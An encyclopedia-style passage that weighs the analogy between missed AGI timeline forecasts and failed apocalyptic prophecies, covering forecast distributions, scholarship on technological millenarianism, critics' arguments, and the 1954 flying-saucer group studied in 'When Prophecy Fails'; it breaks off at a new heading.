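# Failed apocalyptic prophecies as an analogy for missed AGI forecasts

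## What the comparison claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Some AI researchers, company leaders and forecasters expect it within a few years, and some of them also expect it to cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Critics often compare these people to religious movements that named a date for the end of the world. Based on this comparison, they predict that believers in the AI forecasts will keep believing when the dates pass without the predicted events.

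### Timeline forecasts

A timeline forecast predicts when AGI, or some milestone on the way to it, will arrive. The milestone matters as much as the date, because people mean different things by AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, gives separate dates for two milestones. The first is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The second is the arrival of an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster could be right about the first date and wrong by years about the second.

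A careful forecaster also spreads probability over many dates instead of naming one. Here is an invented forecast, made at the start of 2026:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 16% | 20% |
| 2028 | 13% | 33% |
| 2029 | 10% | 43% |
| 2030 | 8% | 51% |
| 2031 | 6% | 57% |
| 2032 | 5% | 62% |
| 2033–2035 | 10% | 72% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 87% |
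| Later or never | 13% | 100% |

The forecaster's most likely year for AGI (the mode) is 2027, but the median date, by which they give a 50% chance of arrival, is near the end of 2030. The median is later because AGI could easily arrive decades after 2027 but can't arrive before tomorrow, which gives the distribution a long tail on one side. So the forecaster can truthfully tell a journalist that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI and that there is an 80% chance it won't arrive by the end of that year.

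Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of fast AI progress, in their modal year, while their medians were somewhat later. When the group published new forecasts, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and reported the gap as a delay. The AI Futures Project tried to correct this mistake in January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The forecasters were partly to blame, and admitted that they had not reported their old medians very prominently.

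Suppose that 2027 ends without AGI and the invented forecaster has learned nothing else. The forecaster removes the 20% assigned to 2026 and 2027 and scales the remaining 80% up to 100%, so the probability of each later year grows by a quarter. The most likely year becomes 2028, and the median moves to 2032. The forecaster has only applied the distribution published at the start, though to an outsider this looks a lot like a sect postponing its date by a year.

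### Millenarian movements and the lesson of failed prophecy

A millenarian movement is a group that expects the world to change suddenly, totally and soon, often through catastrophe. The word comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, and "apocalyptic movement" means much the same thing. The encyclopedia article *Millenarism* limits the term to religious movements that expect salvation to be imminent, total (bringing perfection, not just improvement), ultimate (irreversible), this-worldly and collective (received by the faithful as a group). Most such movements also have a charismatic leader, a sharp distinction between followers and everyone else, and a belief that history follows a plan.

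Later scholars loosened this definition. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), an entry in a scholarly dictionary of such movements, follows the religion scholar Catherine Wessinger in allowing the salvation to be heavenly or earthly and in counting secular groups, such as UFO movements that await help from extraterrestrials. It also includes an "avertive" type, whose members think the right human response can prevent the catastrophe. The older definition excludes AI forecasters unless one first shows that they form a religion. The newer one may well include them, but it also covers strands of Marxism, so we learn less about a group from knowing that it qualifies. CenSAMM also notes that people have used millenarian language to discredit political rivals as fanatics, which is a reason to use the label with some care.

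The prediction about what believers do next comes from the social psychologist Leon Festinger. In the 1950s he proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their own conduct, and that they reduce it by changing one of them. Suppose a woman gives up her job because she believes the world will end in December. In January she has to reconcile having staked her career on the date with the date being wrong. She can drop the belief, but then she has to admit that she lost the job for nothing. Or she can keep the belief and explain the date away. That is easier if other people agree with her, so she has a motive to persuade them.

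Festinger and two colleagues reported this reaction in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), their book about a small group that expected a flood, and a rescue by flying saucers, in December 1954. They hypothesized that it occurs only when believers are deeply invested and have social support. The popular lesson, that failed prophecy strengthens belief, mostly omits these conditions. Lyman, in *The Spectator*, calls the book "scripture in the field of psychology" but reports that its account was false. That finding comes from Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which used newly opened archives to show that the leader recanted and the group dissolved.

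The lesson was also only ever part of the scholarly view. *Millenarism* cites Festinger's book for the point that some groups survive, but describes the passing of a predicted date as a serious crisis that often disrupts a movement or breaks it up completely. Other movements postpone redemption to a distant future, or reinterpret it as spiritual, and become ordinary religions.

### Three claims that travel together

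A critic who calls AGI belief apocalyptic may be making a claim about what the belief contains, how such beliefs have turned out, or how the believers will behave. Each claim needs different evidence, but critics often don't distinguish between them.

The claim about content is that AI belief resembles apocalyptic belief: a corrupt present, a coming upheaval, then paradise or destruction. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, sets out a six-stage pattern of this kind and fits AI to it. To test the claim, one would closely compare what forecasters wrote with a definition fixed beforehand, and check whether the same pattern fits things that nobody thinks of as religious. Thelot's pattern does fit such things, since one of the essay's own illustrations is an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. An asteroid on a collision course would be imminent, total and collective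 in its effects, and anyone with a good telescope could confirm that it was coming. So even a close resemblance to apocalyptic belief doesn't show whether an alarm is false. It might help explain why people find an idea attractive, which is a reason to examine the arguments for it more closely.

Thelot goes further, concluding that the similarities make the warnings less of a concern for policy. That conclusion depends on the claim about track record, that such predictions have always failed and so this one will too. Thelot points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an Issues & Insights editorial, argues the same way from Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation and Jimmy Carter's warning about oil. Supporting the claim requires choosing a defensible reference class, the set of past cases used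 to estimate how likely a new one is, and then counting the cases in it. The two lists don't look much like the same class, since Wikipedia's is mostly religious and the editorial's is secular. Past forecasts of new technologies would be a third class, and some of those came true.

The exact wording of a prediction matters for the count as well. Ehrlich wrote that people *will* starve. The target of the editorial, the former Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon, wrote that the people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. If we are all still here in 2031, a "will" sentence with that date would be false, while the "could" sentence might have been true all along. That makes it harder to refute, which is a weakness in a forecast, but it also means that one cannot simply enter it in the column of failures. (Carter's warning was a "could" too, and the editorial enters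 it anyway.)

The remaining claim is that believers will not change their minds when the dates pass. It concerns how believers behave, not whether they are right about AI, since a forecaster can be stubborn and right, or revise readily and be wrong every time. Testing it requires dated statements from before and after the disappointment, field studies of groups whose dates passed, and experiments on how people treat evidence against their views. General impressions of mood are not much use. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews, done for *MIT Technology Review*, with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. After a run of setbacks, they still held that AGI is possible and extremely dangerous. But that belief has no date that could have passed, so testing the claim depends on whether the same people moved their timelines.

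### Doubling down, rescheduling and revision

Critics do not always give forecasters credit for changing their minds. When one of AI 2027's creators gave a later date, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus announced the change under the headline *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. "Postponed" could describe a preacher who moves Judgment Day to next spring or an engineer who moves a launch after looking at new test results. If holding to a date and changing it both count as fanaticism, the claim about stubbornness no longer predicts anything.

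Doubling down means keeping or raising one's confidence in a belief after evidence against it, with no new evidence for it. For example, a forecaster might give a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. She doubles down if the year ends without AGI and she says in January that she is surer than ever it is about to arrive, without citing any new evidence. Everyday usage is looser. The AI Futures Project wrote in April 2026 that some AI company researchers were "doubling down" on early dates for automated AI research. Those dates had not passed, and coding agents had just improved faster than the group expected, so the phrase meant only that the researchers were sticking to their earlier claims.

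Rescheduling means naming a new date after the old one fails, while keeping the rest of the belief. For example, a preacher calculates from scripture that the world will end in March. When it doesn't, he concludes that he miscounted by a year, but he keeps his method and is as certain of the new date as he was of the old one.

Revision is a stated change to a forecast's date or probability, in either direction, with the evidence that caused it. In the April 2026 update of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the length of software task AI can complete seemed to be doubling about every 4 months, rather than every 5.5 months as he had previously estimated. During 2025 he had moved his AGI median later, from 2028 to about 2030, as events progressed more slowly than in the scenario.

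Rescheduling is not always easy to tell from revision, since anyone can attach a reason to a new date. It helps to know whether the forecaster said beforehand what would count as bad news. The direction of the changes also matters, because moving a date *earlier* on good news is revision but shows little about how someone responds to disappointment. A third test is to compare the new forecast with the old distribution. The invented forecaster in the table, whose modal year moved from 2027 to 2028, was revising, since the passing of the year was the evidence and the published figures already determined how far to move. Someone who put 90% on 2027, saw nothing happen, and then put 90% on 2028 has rescheduled, because a miss that large should have reduced their trust in whatever method produced the 90%.

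### When a forecast can fail

All of this assumes a disconfirmation, meaning an event, or the absence of one, that counts against the belief. A timeline forecast can be disconfirmed only when its date passes or when someone grades its predictions about what would happen before then.

The more probability a forecast placed on AGI arriving by a certain date, the more it counts against the forecast if that date passes without AGI. If 2027 ends without AGI, that would be mild evidence against the forecaster in the table, who gave 20%, and strong evidence against one who gave 90%. A single missed median is weak evidence, since about half of all events should arrive after a well-calibrated forecaster's median date, so only a run of misses in the same direction would show a bias.

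Specific intermediate predictions allow a forecast to be checked earlier. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with events and put quantitative progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI's annual revenue would be $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published each one with its resolution so that others can dispute the grades.

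Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a wider survey whose forecasts also erred in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project, the survey's respondents expected a score of 88% on the same software test by the end of 2025, against an actual 81%, and guessed AI company revenues at about half their actual level. These results look more like a forecast that was somewhat too fast on some measures and too slow on others than like a prophecy failing outright.

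It is too early to judge many predictions even in this way. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another forecast of AGI by 2027 and rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also usefully specifies in advance what evidence would change each verdict. Such grades test only the predicted path to AGI. Revenue and test scores could match a forecast exactly for two years, and AGI could still fail to arrive at the end of that path.

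As of December 2026, the year in the title of *AI 2027* has not begun. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts back toward 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, citing new evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Critics who already call the scenario a failed prophecy are judging it too early, as is anyone who calls it a success.

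## How closely AGI belief resembles apocalyptic belief

Since the 1990s, scholars have read what believers write and spent time among them to find out whether AGI belief resembles apocalyptic belief. They can make this comparison without waiting for 2027 or any other forecast date. Most of this work is older than the current forecasts. It covers the singularity, a predicted point at which machines improve themselves so fast that no one can foresee what comes next, and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to escape biological limits such as aging and death.

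### What scholars of religion found

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, made the best-known academic version of the comparison in his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI" and in later work. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (Crockford, 2021) summarizes his argument. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers expected this world to end soon and a new order of perfected humans to replace it. Geraci found much the same expectation in writers on AI such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In both traditions, an absolute break separates a bad old age from a perfect new one, and the break is inevitable. Where the ancient writers hoped for purified bodies, the modern ones hope to upload their minds into machines.

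Geraci did not claim a perfect fit. The AI writers think the present is ignorant and inadequate, where the ancient writers thought it was evil, and evolution does the work that God used to do. He also noticed that the story changes with the country. In Japan, he argued, the Shinto idea that a spirit lives in every object makes robots welcome in public and even religious life, and the roboticist Ichiro Kato imagined a future society of robots, humans and cyborgs working together. If the apocalyptic story came straight from the technology, it should be just as common there. (Japanese science fiction has no shortage of apocalypses, so the contrast may be weaker than it sounds.)

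Crockford's term is technological millenarianism, which she uses loosely for the belief that new technology will suddenly perfect humanity or destroy it. Her survey covers the singularity, eugenics, the freezing of corpses for later revival, and the Raelians, a UFO religion that announced in 2002 that it had cloned a human baby. It also covers gene editing, which doctors in China used on a lung cancer patient in 2016. Like the newer definitions of millenarianism, the category is too broad to tell us much, because it includes both a false cloning claim and a real medical technique.

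Texts also don't show what believers do when they get together. In 2016 an anthropologist attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university. About 60 people were there, most of them young men studying philosophy or the sciences. One speaker urged them to phase out suffering by redesigning human minds, and blamed greed and discontent on the messiness of natural selection. When the anthropologist said in a discussion group that the organizers' search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

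The same anthropologist found dread rather than hope on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, works on AI safety. In 2010 a member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped build it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. Yudkowsky wrote that the post had psychologically harmed some readers, and banned the topic. Other members pointed out that the idea resembled what they had been taught in Sunday school. Probably nothing else in the AI literature matches a religious idea more closely, even though 84% of those who answered a question on religion in a 2016 survey of the community held no religious views. But this was one member's thought experiment, and the anthropologist chose it because it was illuminating, so it may not be typical.

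### Hughes's types and their biases

The sociologist James Hughes sorts apocalyptic beliefs by what believers think people can do about the end, whereas much of this literature treats them as a single thing. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), starts from three positions in Christian theology and identifies secular versions of each.

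Premillennialists believe that everything will get much worse before Christ returns, and that nobody can change the timetable. Believers can only save souls. Hughes counts classical Marxism as premillennialist because the impersonal workings of capitalism bring on the revolution, and the revolutionaries mainly explain it to the workers. Kurzweil is similar in one respect, since he insists that technology has kept accelerating through wars, plagues and depressions.

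Postmillennialists think people have to build the perfect world themselves, a belief that inspired campaigns against slavery and alcohol as well as movements for theocracy. Crockford suggests that technological optimists may belong in this category.

Amillennialists believe that the great event has already happened, or is happening now, even though bad things continue. The founder of the Oneida Community, a nineteenth-century commune in New York State, taught that the Second Coming had occurred in AD 70. Until recently, this type of belief seemed the least relevant to AI, but Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded to the release of the model GPT-6 Astra by announcing the age of AGI. People who say AGI has already arrived no longer make a forecast that can fail. They may also be right, depending on the definition of AGI,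 and the theological comparison doesn't help decide whether they are.

Hughes uses this history to identify four biases to watch for in anyone thinking about catastrophic risks. Some of the AI examples in the last column are his, and the rest came later.

| Bias | The mistake | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian | Overrating the chance of a wonderful outcome | Kurzweil admits that machines could destroy humanity but stays uniformly enthusiastic |
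| Apocalyptic | Overrating the chance of a terrible outcome | A reader who treats any new AI ability as proof of doom |
| Fatalist | Thinking that nothing people do can affect the outcome | Singularity writers who doubt that wars, bans or incompetence could slow the technology |
| Messianic | Thinking that one person, group or project has a unique role in history | A company leader who is sure that only their company can build AI safely |

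O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses today's technology "prophets" of messianism for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it.

Some survey evidence suggests that fatalism matters in practice. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought divine forces controlled the apocalypse were less likely to support measures to prevent it. That research was about apocalyptic belief in general, not AI. AI pessimists who campaign for regulation are trying to prevent the catastrophe they predict, so they aren't fatalists.

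Hughes thinks all four biases lead people to underrate ordinary politics. Believers either see no point in it or find it too slow, and those who find it too slow may start to favor authoritarian leaders or violence. A critic could use his list to make a more specific criticism of a particular forecaster than calling their beliefs a "cult".

### Four hostile versions

Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026) summarizes an essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI start-ups. According to the summary, he charges that the AI safety movement has become a "millenarian apocalypse cult" with extreme beliefs about airstrikes on data centers. The summary also includes an argument that doesn't depend on calling the movement a cult. It holds that AI doesn't want anything, including to kill us, because it is math and code and never went through the struggle for survival that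 shaped living things. Andreessen (2023) also insisted that people own and control AI, as they do any other technology.

That argument doesn't rule out the best-known scenario of AI catastrophe, which doesn't require a machine with wants in Andreessen's sense. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI programmed to make as many paperclips as possible uses up everything in the universe to do so, because nobody set a limit. Andreessen's warning about millenarians is also odd, because in the same essay he promises faster growth, a flood of scientific discoveries, a golden age of the arts and less bloodshed in war. According to *AGI and the Tower of Babble*, a hostile blog post from Mind War, he has since told the podcaster Joe Rogan that every major chatbot has already achieved AGI, which would put him close to the amillennialists in Hughes's scheme.

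The journalist Will Douglas Heaven sees AGI itself as the problem, whether people expect it to save us or kill us. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025) describes the dream of a machine that can do everything as "unmoored from reality". *Intelligence artificielle générale* (Guillaud, 2025) lists what Heaven considers the ingredients of a conspiracy theory: a scheme flexible enough to keep belief alive when events go wrong, a better future that depends on believers uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of rescue from the horrors of this world. Heaven finds nearly all of them in AGI.

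The flexible scheme describes how believers behave rather than what they believe. The rest of the resemblance depends largely on whose belief one examines. The anthropologist of religion Jeremy Cohen told Heaven that he found magical thinking in "the popular imagination around AGI", a remark reproduced in HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025). That could be true even if the people who build forecasting models don't think this way. AGI has also become harder to dismiss as a dream since Heaven wrote, because company leaders now argue about whether it is already here.

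The computer scientist Ben Recht has lived near San Francisco for over a decade and says he has been surrounded there by a "millenarian death cult". He sees its use of computing as new. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) argues that charts, numbers and simulations give prophecy an "illusory objectivity", as they did for the population forecasts of the 1970s. Drawing on the science policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff, he objects that a quantified forecast turns a question about values into a technical one and shuts out everybody without the approved expertise. This is a fair complaint about who gets to decide, but it would apply equally to accurate forecasts. Recht partly concedes this, noting that climate activists use rather similar language and simulations and that he is more sympathetic to them.

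In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball blames the AI industry for setting the terms of the debate, drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us. He writes that the real counterargument concerns the framing, not the numbers. But most people would like to know about the numbers. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, one of the researchers Ball criticizes, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. A better frame won't show whether there are good reasons for an estimate like that.

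These four critics describe different groups. The cult Andreessen describes wants to stop the AI companies. Ball says the companies spread the story, and Recht says the doom scenarios describe what the companies want to build. Heaven would include the optimists, Andreessen among them. *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought* (2022), by the political theorist Ben Jones, helps explain how critics can apply one label to such different groups. It revives the philosopher Hans Blumenberg's complaint from the 1960s that people use such labels as weapons.

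### The shared features

Taking the features one at a time gives a more mixed picture than any of the polemics.

The belief that the present world is corrupt is the apocalyptic element that AGI belief matches least. Transhumanists do complain, mainly that bodies decay and that evolution left us unhappy, and Geraci was right that these complaints echo older ones about the flesh. But a forecaster who fears extinction need not share them, and the fear makes more sense for someone who rather likes the world as it is and wants it to continue.

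AGI belief resembles apocalyptic belief much more closely in expecting an imminent break. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and Kurzweil expects the singularity around 2045. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom Hughes cites, noticed that most such predictions fall within the predictor's expected lifetime, which suggests that hope is influencing the dates. Whether Vinge's prediction has failed depends on which deadline is used. Hughes gives it as 2023, which has passed, but Crockford adds that Vinge said "no later than 2030", which hasn't.

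The resemblance depends on the kind of break predicted as well as its date. Blumenberg argued that religious prophecy describes an event that breaks into history from outside, whereas the idea of progress extends a pattern already present. Most AGI timeline forecasts clearly fit his description of progress, since they extend a measured trend. The singularity is harder to classify because its proponents extend trends to predict it, then say that trends can't be used to predict anything beyond a certain point.

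The elect are the people who know what is coming and will survive it. Some singularity writing includes such a group quite literally. It predicts that people who adopt life extension early will live long enough to upload their minds, while the rest may be left behind, which is why some call the singularity the "techno-rapture". Moravec warned that an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbors "is likely to be eaten". In forecasts of extinction, however, the people who predicted it die with everyone else. They still have a sense of knowing something important that most people have missed, but epidemiologists must feel that too in the early weeks of a pandemic.

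The resemblance critics mention most is the expectation of either salvation or ruin. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects to presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption that leaves out data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. A lot of writing about AI is all-or-nothing in this way, and middling outcomes deserve more attention than they get.

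Still, the bleaker AI forecasts predict a different kind of ruin from traditional religion. Hughes observes that very few faiths have foretold an end with nothing good after it. In Christian prophecy, the tribulations lead to the kingdom of God. Even Ragnarok, the Norse myth in which gods and humans are defeated and the earth perishes, ends with a new earth and a few survivors living in peace. The idea of a final catastrophe without redemption became popular only in more secular times, and the list of possible causes has grown since the invention of nuclear weapons. So a bare forecast of human extinction is more like the fear of nuclear war, which had a real basis, than like the Book of Revelation.

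### The differences

AGI forecasts come with a physical mechanism. The mathematician I. J. Good described its core in the 1960s, arguing that if people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a still better one, and so on. The mechanism requires no miracle, and critics can dispute specific steps in it. In 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that bottlenecks and diminishing returns would keep progress roughly linear. He also argued that each algorithm could do only its own narrow task, which was reasonable to think of the Go programs of the time but is clearly wrong about today's chatbots. His argument about bottlenecks is still unresolved.

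If a forecast has a mechanism behind it, people can argue about the mechanism and not just the character of those who believe the forecast. A mechanism doesn't make a forecast true, though. Marx had one, and so did Paul Ehrlich when he predicted mass famine.

The forecasts also include steps that anyone can measure before the end arrives. Religious movements look for signs along the way too. In the 1970s, premillennialists read the European Union and the re-creation of Israel as stages in the biblical timetable. The historian Richard Landes calls the state of mind in which everything looks like a sign "semiotic arousal". AI forecasters differ in publishing numbers beforehand, so others can see when they are wrong. When AI 2027's predictions for its first year were graded, some of the numbers turned out to be too high and some too low.

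Recht isn't impressed by the predictions that have come true. In his view, the scenarios in AI 2027 come from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, whose companies then spend trillions of dollars on making them happen. He calls them "design documents, not forecasts." He is partly right. A company that plans to raise its revenue and then does so hasn't confirmed a theory of intelligence, and forecasters who rely on company plans should get less credit for matching them. But spending money on a goal doesn't guarantee reaching it, as nuclear fusion shows. And if Recht is right that the richest companies in the world are trying to build what the forecasters describe, that is a reason to take the forecasts more seriously, and a difference from apocalyptic sects, which have never had that kind of help with their prophecies.

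Open disagreement is another difference, though a limited one. Bostrom worries about machine superintelligence but rejects predictions of a singularity. Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, agreed about which technologies were coming and roughly when, but disagreed about whether to welcome them. In 2000 Joy called for a voluntary worldwide halt to work on the riskiest ones. Religious movements also argue, often bitterly, so the treatment of dissenters matters more than whether they exist. Hughes warns that millennialists tend to treat people with slightly different beliefs as worse than outright enemies. Yudkowsky's ban on discussing Roko's idea weakens the contrast, even if he meant it to protect people. But in most published disputes about timelines, each side quotes the other's figures.

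Apocalyptic believers are usually pictured as giving things up for their belief, though some preachers have profited from it. At an AI company, believing that AGI is near can be part of the job, and saying so can help raise the next round of investment. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* contends that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. Not everyone fits this account. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the technology's dangers, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before issuing the warnings that upset Ball. Critics can have financial interests too, since an investor in AI start-ups has a reason to oppose government regulation of them.

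The money also complicates any test of the claim that believers won't change their minds. An executive who keeps promising AGI after a missed date could be acting out of cognitive dissonance, as Festinger's theory describes, but could also be trying to make sales, which the theory doesn't cover.

### What follows from a resemblance

Even if the resemblance were much closer, critics would still have to show that AI forecasters got their ideas from religion and that ideas with a religious origin are false.

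Jones explains why imagery resembling that of apocalyptic religion doesn't show that a text was influenced by it. A text with that influence will contain catastrophes, but so will histories of war. Inferring the influence from the catastrophes is like seeing a wet driveway and concluding that it rained, when the neighbor may have a sprinkler. Jones gives the example of two scholars who heard an allusion to the Book of Revelation when George W. Bush announced strikes on Afghanistan in 2001 and said that terrorists might burrow deeper into caves. In Revelation, the powerful hide in caves from the wrath of God, but the Taliban did hide in caves, which seems enough to explain Bush's remark.

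Jones would count writers as influenced by apocalyptic religion only if they refer explicitly to its texts, figures or ideas. Some AI writers do. The futurist John Smart compares his own scenario with the theology of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who expected humanity to reach an "Omega Point" of union with God, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber borrowed the word Omega for the singularity. Kurzweil put a joke picture of himself in *The Singularity Is Near*, holding up a sign like a street prophet. The picture shows that he had heard the comparison, but it is weak evidence that he got his ideas from apocalyptic religion. Jones says we can't know whether religion influenced forecasters who write about trend lines and never mention scripture. He admits that his rule will miss some real influences, but he thinks that's better than damaging people's reputations on a guess.

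Even if someone proved that the forecast draws on religion, it could still be correct. The "repressed ancient anxieties" that Thelot finds in the warnings could be about something real. Hughes handles this better than most of the critics because he separates the bias from the risk. He says that his chapter is not about whether any particular forecast is accurate, and that a realistic assessment may give good grounds for great pessimism. His example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when apocalyptic anxiety was "entirely warranted". He recommends a kind of cognitive therapy in which people notice their utopian, apocalyptic, fatalist or messianic reaction, check whether it has led them to ignore other explanations, and then look at the risk again.

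His best example is the Year 2000 bug. Old software stored years as two digits, so computers might have mistaken 2000 for 1900 and failed. Some Christians saw a portent of the end times, and secular survivalists bought generators, guns and food. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and January 1 passed with very few problems. Many analysts think the repairs prevented serious failures, although how much of the spending was necessary is still disputed. The bug and the hysteria were both real, but nobody could have discovered the bug by studying the hysteria. When people act on a prediction of disaster and the disaster doesn't come, the prediction looks the same from outside as one that was simply wrong, so the Year 2000 bug could be counted as another failed apocalypse.

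The resemblance has one legitimate use. If it helps explain an idea's appeal, then the fact that many clever people believe the idea is weaker evidence that it is true. So a reader who finds the parallels convincing should probably give less weight to confident statements by AI researchers, including Hubinger's 10%, and to dates that fall conveniently within a lifetime. The same goes for optimistic claims, such as Andreessen's golden age. But the parallels are no reason to discount a benchmark score or an argument that the reader can check.

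We can't tell from interpretive work how big the discount should be. None of these authors took a random sample of AI forecasts and scored it against the same preset criteria as, say, official reports on pandemics or climate change. Without such a comparison, we don't know whether AGI belief is unusually apocalyptic or whether most writing about large dangers sounds like this. The choice of texts is also a problem. Geraci, Hughes and Crockford all rely on Kurzweil and Moravec, the most colorful writers available, who are much closer to the religious pattern than a group that publishes probability distributions and grades its own misses. Jones also complains that interpreters who look for apocalyptic themes tend to find them.

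Readers also can't learn from these texts what believers will do after a predicted date passes and the prophecy fails. Hughes counts the Seventh-day Adventists and the Jehovah's Witnesses among the sects that have flourished despite failed prophecies, but he doesn't examine how they did it or how many other groups didn't flourish.

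## The 1954 flying saucer group and what the archive shows

The prediction that AI forecasters will cling to their belief depends heavily on one small group. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials were sending her messages. She received them by automatic writing, in which a spirit or another outside force supposedly moves the writer's hand. One of the senders identified himself as Jesus Christ, and Martin came to believe that she was the Virgin Mary reincarnated. She announced that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

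Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health center in East Lansing, and his wife Lillian. The couple had been medical missionaries in Egypt before they took up UFOs and the occult. Charles sent out press releases about the flood, and a Chicago newspaper ran a story. Three social psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, read about the group while working on a theory of failed prophecies. As they explained in *When Prophecy Fails*, they had relied mainly on historical records until then. This group gave them a chance to study a prophecy before it failed, so they and several paid observers joined, posing as believers.

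### The theory and the night of the flood

Festinger, Riecken and Schachter expected believers to respond to a failed prophecy by keeping the belief and trying harder to convert other people, provided that five conditions held:

1. The believer is deeply convinced, and the belief affects how they act.
2. They have done something important for its sake that is hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough about the real world for events to refute it clearly.
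4. Events do refute it, and the believer recognizes this.
5. Other believers support them.

Conviction and sacrifice make the belief hard to give up, while the prophecy's obvious failure pushes the believer to abandon it. Someone alone would probably give in, but the members of a group can help each other keep believing.

The hypothesis is hard to refute even with all five conditions. If a group gives up after its date passes, a defender of the theory can say the members weren't committed enough, since the psychologists set no minimum level of commitment. They did consider Martin's closest followers committed enough. Some had left jobs, dropped their studies or given away possessions, and the university dismissed Laughead shortly before the predicted flood because he kept promoting Martin's teachings.

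In the psychologists' account, a caller who introduced himself as Captain Video told Martin on December 17 that a saucer would land in her backyard at four that afternoon. He was probably a prankster, but the group took him seriously and removed all the metal from their clothes because they believed saucer travel required it. When nothing landed, they decided it had been a practice session.

On the evening of December 20 they waited again, this time for a visitor who was due at midnight and would take them to a saucer. They had rehearsed a password ("I left my hat at home") and removed their zippers and bra straps. At 12:05 somebody noticed that another clock in the room showed 11:55, but then that clock struck midnight too. By four in the morning Martin was crying. At 4:45 she wrote a new message, later known as the Christmas message, which explained that the little group had spread so much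 light that God had called off the flood.

Before that night the group had turned away most reporters. Afterward its members telephoned the newspapers and invited the press on Christmas Eve, when they sang carols and waited for spacemen in front of some 200 unruly spectators. Festinger and his colleagues took this as the burst of recruiting they had predicted. They wrote that Martin and the Laugheads came through with their faith "firm, unshaken and lasting", and blamed legal trouble for the end of the group. Martin left Chicago under threat of arrest and commitment to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads had to fight for custody of their children after relatives questioned Charles's sanity. The psychologists thought the same mechanism could explain the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in 1844, and hinted that it could explain the first Christians.

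Even in this account, many people gave up or had never believed much. Of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, the psychologists counted eight as heavily committed, seven as somewhat doubtful and eighteen as hardly members. A new follower whom they called Manya went out for a drink with her boyfriend after the first disappointment and never came back.

Departures like hers can make a group look more fervent without anyone in it becoming more certain, because the average conviction rises when doubters leave. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, described this effect in his essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs". A forum post about Kelly's paper pointed out that he relied on *When Prophecy Fails* as a source, so the people whom critics compare to Martin's followers had trusted the book too.

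### Recruiting before the date

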